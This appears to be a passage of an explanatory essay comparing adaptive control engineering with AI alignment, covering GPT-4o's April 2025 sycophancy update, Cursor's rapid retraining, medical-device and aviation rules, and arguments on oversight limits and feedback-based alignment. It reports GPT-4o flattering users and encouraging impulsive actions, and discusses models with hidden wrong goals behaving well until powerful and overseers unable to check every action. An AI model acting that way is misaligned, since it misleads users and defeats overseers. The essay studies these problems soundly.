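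NASA drew on the X-15 to design the adaptive part of the controller for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. Like the MH-96, this part lowers the gain when it detects unwanted oscillation. But it adjusts a fixed-gain controller, and it raises the gain only when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion along more than 100 trajectories, and the software performed as intended on the rocket's first flight. One launch provides almost no information about the failure rate. Most of the evidence for this controller comes from analysis, which is possible because the controller is simple.

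### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial language models adapt more slowly, because the developer collects data, trains a new version and decides whether to release it. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. The update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

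OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

A small example shows how a modest change in weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose that flattery lowers the main reward by 0.5 and raises the user rating by 1. If the user rating has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, flattery changes the total by

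$$w - 0.5(1-w) = 1.5\,w - 0.5.$$

Training discourages flattery as long as $w$ is below one third and encourages it above that. A developer who raised $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4 would start encouraging flattery, even though the main reward still counted for more.

OpenAI tested the update before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that testers had instructions to look at tone and style, not specifically at sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users liked it in A/B tests, in which some users receive the new version and others the old one. But a model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well in a test of that approval, so the A/B tests gave little independent evidence, and the testers' doubts deserved more weight than their number suggested.

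OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Free users had the earlier version back by the next day, with paying users to follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback was possible because the previous weights still existed and the harm built up over days, but it could not undo any bad advice that users had already followed. The X-15-3 would have had to return to an earlier gain within seconds.

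The episode is also weak evidence about learning from users in general. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, and companies rarely publish equally detailed accounts of updates that went well.

### Training on live use several times a day

Some products have since shortened the cycle. Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, reported in September 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward is

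$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Anysphere reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The self-evolving agents of the previous section chose their own updates, but here the company runs the training and can stop it. The faster cycle still leaves less time for tests. Anysphere reported that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next takes one and a half to two hours. If that cycle ran around the clock, the company would have released about a dozen newer versions by the time a day-long safety test finished. Acceptance is also an incomplete measure, because a programmer may accept code that works but contains a security flaw.

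### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Regulators face the same difficulty when a product changes after they have approved it. In the United States, a law of December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the approved plan without a new application.

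For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover extending the program to tumours. The regulator thus approves a gate and a range of permitted changes, comparable to the ball in Scrivens's tests.

Such a gate can still let a worse version through. With 400 stroke scans, a measured detection rate of 92% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, so the test can easily miss a real loss of one point. And if each version only had to come within half a point of the one before, twenty updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum prevents this, as long as the test scans still resemble those of the hospital's patients.

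The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically or people make, and it allows versions to differ between hospitals. American rules therefore don't prohibit a medical device that learns in use, but the manufacturer has to say in advance what may change and how it will check the result. This is easier for a new scanner than for open-ended learning.

### Aviation and frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a narrower scope in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The guidance covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes models that continue to learn in operation. An airline's data may still help train a later version, but the developer must show that the new version is safe before it flies.

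The boundary follows from the evidence EASA asks developers for, which covers the training data, training process and tests of one particular model. Online learning would change that model in flight, which creates the same burden of proof as the self-adjusting cruise control.

Such a restriction shows what a regulator can verify with current methods, but it doesn't prove that safe online learning is impossible. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten describe the same obstacle in spaceflight, where certification makes many adaptive designs infeasible because engineers cannot analyse their stability for complex models or cannot relate the analysis to classical requirements. NASA still adopted an adaptive controller for a rocket meant to carry astronauts, choosing one simple enough to connect directly to classical stability margins.

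Freezing a controller also has risks that are harder to see in accident records. When a fixed controller fails after damage that an adaptive one could have handled, investigators record the damage as the cause. NASA's review of launch-vehicle data from 1990 to 2002 found that advanced guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. Advanced guidance and control includes more than adaptation, so the figure doesn't show how many vehicles adaptation would have saved.

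## Arguments that alignment faces the same limits

Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, has no equivalent of the stability margins that let NASA accept an adaptive controller for its rocket. Several writers have still used control theory, or analogies with it, to argue either that alignment can't last while a system keeps learning or that it can last only with continual feedback. Each argument is easier to judge once we identify what it treats as the plant, the controller and the disturbance, and ask whether any quantity is conserved.

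### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up Landry's work, argue that nobody can keep self-sufficient learning machines safe for people. Self-sufficient machines would run all the mines, factories and power stations needed to make their own replacement parts. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents the conclusion at full strength: building such a system so that it is compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that argues only for the theory's plausibility, sets out nine steps, which reduce to five premises and a conclusion:

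1. No system can sense, predict and control all the effects of its own actions.
2. Machines that repair, upgrade and copy themselves therefore keep producing variants that nobody foresaw, and some of these favour their own growth.
3. Selection favours the variants that grow over those that serve the original goals.
4. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
5. Machines need conditions that are deadly to biological life, and they have a competitive advantage over it.

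So the machines eventually destroy biological life, whatever goals they started with.

In this argument, the plant is the whole population of machines and its surroundings, the disturbance is the stream of unforeseen variants, and the controller is the machines' own equipment for detecting and correcting those variants. Because people are not the controller, the argument is meant to hold even if the machines are far more intelligent than people and share human goals at the start. The argument has no conserved quantity. Premise 4 compares the control needed with the control possible, but neither has a unit.

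Defenders and critics agree that premise 4 is the crux. When a reader asked for its proof, a defender replied that people had to understand the shape of the argument before a formal version would be useful. The summary offers an intuition instead. Gas pressure is predictable because the motions of the atoms average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are not, because small errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, no model of it stays accurate for long. But a controller doesn't always need long-range predictions. Cruise control holds a set speed without predicting next month's headwinds, because it corrects errors as they appear.

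A small model shows what premise 4 requires. Suppose a growth-oriented variant makes 5% more copies per production cycle than an ordinary component, and inspections remove 10% of such variants in each cycle. Their number then changes by a factor of $1.05 \times 0.90 = 0.945$ per cycle, so each line of variants dies out. If one new variant appears per cycle, about 18 exist at any time. If inspections remove only 3%, the factor is about 1.02 and the variants spread. Control in this model therefore depends on inspections removing variants faster than they multiply, and premise 4 is the claim that every possible system eventually fails to do this. That would follow if selection always produced variants that evade inspection faster than the inspections improve, as some cancers evade the immune system. This may happen, but nobody has derived or measured the rates.

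### Whether errors have to accumulate

In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic objects that small errors need not compound. The critic argues that engineers keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by adding backups, and that a more intelligent system should be better at this. A defender answers with the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier disasters had already led to more checks. The case shows that layers of checks can fail together, but not that failures must accumulate until the whole system is out of control.

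Information theory strengthens the objection. Selection needs variation, and redundancy can make the copying errors that supply it as rare as a designer wants. If a machine stores three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote, an error rate of one in 1,000 falls to about three in a million, and more copies reduce it further.

The defenders accept that this works for bits. Their better reply is that a learning system also changes by design. A perfectly preserved instruction can have new effects when the parts around it change, and no error-correcting code detects that. This is a real difficulty, similar to that of the agent note that was useful in one project and dangerous in another. But it doesn't establish premise 4, that no method of checking could ever keep up.

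### The comparison with perpetual motion

*Designing for perpetual control* adds the argument that if only a tiny fraction of the ways a machine could modify itself are safe, a machine that keeps modifying itself will eventually make an unsafe change. The essay opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who calls lasting safety for such systems "a perpetual motion problem".

Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, so a machine that does work without receiving energy from outside must run down. No comparable law is known for safety. A self-sufficient machine also does receive energy from outside, just as a refrigerator keeps food cold for as long as someone supplies electricity. The isolated agent societies in the trilemma of Wang and colleagues fit the analogy better, since they receive no new information about human values, but even they can keep the information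 they started with.

The argument from time also requires a lower limit on the yearly risk. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% every year, failure within 500 years is 99% likely. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2% forever. Even a constant risk of one in a million per year adds up to only 0.05% over 500 years, the period within which Landry expects such machines to cause extinction. The conclusion therefore depends on how large the yearly risk is and whether it falls, and the argument includes no figures for either.

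One reply to the essay is that humanity is also a learning system that keeps changing itself, so the same reasoning would imply that humanity will destroy itself. Some people accept that prediction. A defender of Landry's theory could answer that people have a reason to correct their course because they, unlike the machines, depend on the biosphere. But that answer relies on premise 5 rather than on a general limit to control.

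### What Ashby's law states

Other pessimists appeal to a proved theorem. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby describes a game in which a disturbance makes one of $r$ moves, a regulator sees it and makes one of $c$ replies, and a table gives the outcome of each pair. The law assumes that under any one reply, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

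$$\text{number of distinct outcomes} \ \ge\ \frac{r}{c}.$$

The proof is that each reply can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so $c$ replies can produce it for at most $c$ disturbances. Covering all $r$ disturbances therefore takes at least $r/c$ outcomes. With nine disturbances and three replies, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three.

If variety $V$ is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

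$$V_{\text{outcome}} \ \ge\ V_{\text{disturbance}} - V_{\text{regulator}}.$$

Ashby also gives a version for plants that absorb some disturbances themselves. If up to $k$ disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one reply, the right-hand side falls by $\log k$. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that a popular version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, omits this term and does not hold in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or a lower rate.

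The law is a proved inequality that applies to every regulator, but it doesn't imply a trade-off between adaptivity and safety. If anything, flexible controllers have an advantage under it, because a regulator with more possible responses can hold outcomes within a narrower range without anything else having to get worse.

### What the law implies about a weaker overseer

In the pessimistic argument, the AI system is the source of disturbances and the human overseer is the regulator. A more capable system can take more actions than the overseer has responses for, so by Ashby's law the overseer cannot control the result.

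The law's assumption often fails in this case. Suppose an agent can propose a million different payments, and the overseer can only approve or block each one. If the same reply always led to different outcomes for different proposals, the overseer could not reduce the number of possible outcomes below 500,000. But no money moves whichever payment the overseer blocks, so $k$ is a million and the law sets no limit. The overseer can prevent harm by blocking every payment, if the agent cannot get around the block. To benefit from the agent, however, the overseer has to approve good payments and block bad ones, which requires information about each payment.

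Capability also differs from variety. A chess grandmaster and a beginner choose from the same kinds of legal moves, and the beginner still loses. Similarly, an overseer could have enough replies to satisfy Ashby's law but be unable to tell which one to use. The law gives a necessary condition for control that a weaker overseer may well meet, so the real danger may be something other than a lack of variety.

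The law does limit oversight when the overseer's capacity is fixed. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions per second, each of which only a human judgement can settle, and a person settles one per second. Then 999 out of every 1,000 go unsupervised, however the person divides the time. Ashby describes two ways to ease this limit. The disturbances may be less varied than they look, so that one answer settles many decisions. Or the regulator can build a larger regulator. In Ashby's example, a water bath needs 36,500 temperature corrections in a year, at one bit each, while choosing a suitable thermostat takes about 1,000 bits, so using a thermostat cuts the number of bits the owner must supply that year by a factor of about 36.

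Ashby compares this with a crane, whose operator lifts a heavy load by controlling energy from coal. Conservation of energy rules out a crane that creates energy but allows one that draws on an outside supply. Similarly, Ashby's law allows a person to choose a monitoring program that checks millions of actions. But it doesn't show that the person can recognise a trustworthy monitor, and no program can correctly approve or reject every possible change.

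### Feedback in place of a perfect start

In February 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew the opposite lesson from control theory. Millidge argued that as systems learn continually and improve themselves, each round of change will disturb their values unpredictably. These errors may grow if uncorrected, so no starting point is precise enough. Feedback corrects errors without anyone having to predict them. Millidge concluded that alignment during self-improvement has to come from continual measurement and correction, though a good starting point helps.

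The comparison is with a rocket to Mars. Real spacecraft measure their course and adjust it on the way. Engineers who could only choose the launch angle would miss, and they might even prove, correctly, that any error in the angle grows until the target is out of reach. That proof would not apply to a spacecraft that can correct its course.

Correcting a system after each round of self-improvement can replace the need for a very precise starting point with a much milder requirement on measurement precision. Suppose a system's deviation from its intended values grows by half in each round. After 20 rounds without correction, it is about 3,300 times as large, so keeping it below 0.15 requires a starting deviation below 0.00005. Now suppose that after each round the developers measure the deviation to within 0.1 and remove what they measured. After the first correction, the deviation never exceeds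 0.15, even if it started at 10.

The plant in this argument is the AI system, and the disturbances are the changes that self-improvement makes to its values. The sensors are safety tests and inspections of the model's internals, and developers act on the plant by training the model further or editing it. Landry and Ellen are concerned that adaptation in the plant creates the variants that need control, while Millidge wants adaptation in the controller, where it makes the system safer. A fixed safeguard can fail when conditions change, as when the fixed filter for soft objects performed worse than no filter.

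Control theory makes the danger of delay precise. If the deviation doubles each round and the correction is proportional to a reading that is one round old, no strength of correction keeps the loop stable. A controller that predicts the current deviation may do better, but it needs a good model. Millidge suggests removing the delay by pausing the system after each round until the tests are complete. This works only if the system accepts the pause and developers are willing to wait.

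The critics mainly object that nobody has a sensor for values. Control theory helps when engineers know the target and can measure the distance to it. If developers could measure that distance for values, they could train on the measurement directly and would hardly need control theory. If they have only an imperfect substitute, feedback will optimize the substitute instead, as it did when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings.

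Many pessimists also fear a different failure from the one Millidge describes, in which a system has the wrong goals from the start and behaves well only until it is powerful enough to gain by behaving badly. The readings in the calculation above would then be close to zero while the true deviation was large, so the developers would correct nothing. Feedback is still necessary if values drift during learning, but the argument gives no reason to think the available feedback is sufficient.

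### A formal proposal and its hidden directions

Perrier argues in *Out of Control* (2025) that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from the hardware through training and behaviour to society, and wants researchers to specify what they measure and control at each layer. The aim is to compare safety methods and show when one interferes with another.

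A toy model links two of the layers. The model's weights $w_t$ change with each training update $u_t$, and a safety score $y_t$, such as a measure of toxic language, depends on them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\mathsf T} w_t + v_t.$$

Here $\xi_t$ is noise from training on small batches of data, $v_t$ is measurement noise, and $c$ is a known list of each weight's effect on the score. The model specifies every role that the analogies leave vague: the weights are the plant's state, the training rule is the controller, and $\xi_t$ is the disturbance. Perrier uses a standard estimator to infer the weights from the score and a standard controller to steer them.

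The model also shows how easily such a loop can miss drift. Suppose there are two weights and the score depends only on the first. Noise in the second weight then adds up without affecting the score. If each update contributes an error of typical size 0.01, the second weight has typically drifted by 1 after 10,000 updates, and the estimator has no information about it. The steady-state estimator that Perrier uses therefore doesn't exist when there are two or more weights with independent noise. Developers can read the weights of a real model directly, but they can't read off $c$, the effect of the weights on behaviour, which the toy model assumes they know.

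Perrier discusses several objections. One is that large models are too complex for control theory. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control deal with uncertain systems and can give useful bounds even from approximate models. Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier answers that this affects every method that optimises something, and that robust control can allow for it. The law does affect all such methods, but it is doubtful that robust control can allow for it, because robust control protects against errors up to a stated size, and nobody knows how to measure the size of a mistake in the goal.

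### Language models in control loops

The analogy becomes literal when a language model helps control a physical machine. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey such systems and find that the language model usually acts as a slow supervisor. It chooses settings, such as a target speed, every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. The machine's state and disturbances are then measurable, and many of the language model's problems have familiar equivalents. For example, slow answers act as delays, and failed requests act as lost messages.

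Wrong answers are harder to fit in. Du and Chan treat them as a disturbance $\delta$ in the settings. If the fast loop is stable and $\delta$ is bounded, the whole system should stay near its intended behaviour. In the cruise control from the first section, a target speed that is wrong by at most 5 km/h leads to a lasting speed error of at most 5 km/h.

Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because nobody has a general bound on $\delta$. A language model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities don't reveal its error rate. Du and Chan assume a bound that holds only with some probability, and even that may be too weak. If a supervisor chooses a speed once a minute and makes a gross error once in 10,000 choices, it makes about six gross errors in 1,000 hours. A filter that rejects any target above 110 km/h would limit the damage without a bound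 on $\delta$, but it would still accept a target of 110 km/h outside a school.

Switching between settings can make a system unstable even if each setting is stable on its own. Consider a machine with two deviations, $x$ and $y$. Under the first setting, the next $x$ is $2y$ and the next $y$ is zero. Under the second, the next $y$ is $2x$ and the next $x$ is zero. Either setting, left in place, brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But a supervisor that alternates between them at every step can turn a deviation of 1 into 2, then 4, then 8. Guaranteeing stability therefore requires restricting how often the supervisor may switch, as well as checking each setting.

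Du and Chan find almost no proofs in the literature that cover the language model and the machine together. They also know of no benchmark that measures how stable the loop is when the language model makes errors. Agents that coordinate in ordinary language pose a further problem, because the theory of how networked machines reach agreement assumes that they exchange numbers.

The survey also describes a pattern that looks like a conservation law. Guarantees are strongest when a language model only writes control code that engineers verify before use, weaker when it supervises a running controller, and weakest when it chooses the machine's movements directly. But Du and Chan attribute this pattern to what researchers can currently prove rather than to a fundamental barrier. They expect that a fast, certified filter could let language models control machines more directly.

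### Why Bode's law does not transfer directly

Bode's integral applies to a loop whose sensitivity function engineers can calculate. To calculate one for alignment, they would first have to agree on what counts as the system's state. A model's weights are one candidate, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, its tools and the people it deals with. Each of Perrier's ten layers has different state variables.

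They would also need a linear model, at least for small changes. A small update to a language model can have a large effect, as when one well-rated refund changed how a simulated customer-service agent treated later requests. The information-theoretic versions of Bode's law don't require a linear model, but they still need a defined disturbance. They also limit the size of the plant's input, which has no established connection with whether a system's goals are good.

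Somebody also has to measure both the disturbance and the error. Engineers can measure how much a hill changes a car's speed, but nobody has a scale for how far a week of learning has moved an agent's values. The error is the distance from a target, and when the target is human values, people disagree about what it is and can't specify it completely.

The law does apply to a single safety score if the loop around it is simple enough. Suppose a developer measures every week how far a model's refusal rate is from its target and corrects half of the gap by retraining. If $d_t$ is the deviation that would occur without correction and $w_t$ is the total correction so far, then

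$$y_t = d_t + w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \tfrac12\,y_t.$$

This loop removes any constant shift in the refusal rate and reduces slow drift. But when the disturbance changes sign every week, each correction arrives a week late, so the loop makes the swings a third larger. The average of $\ln|S|$ over all frequencies is exactly zero, as Bode's law requires. The developer can choose a gentler correction, which amplifies the fast swings less but lets more of the slow drift through. This analysis covers only the refusal rate, so the average would stay at zero even if the model started writing less secure code.
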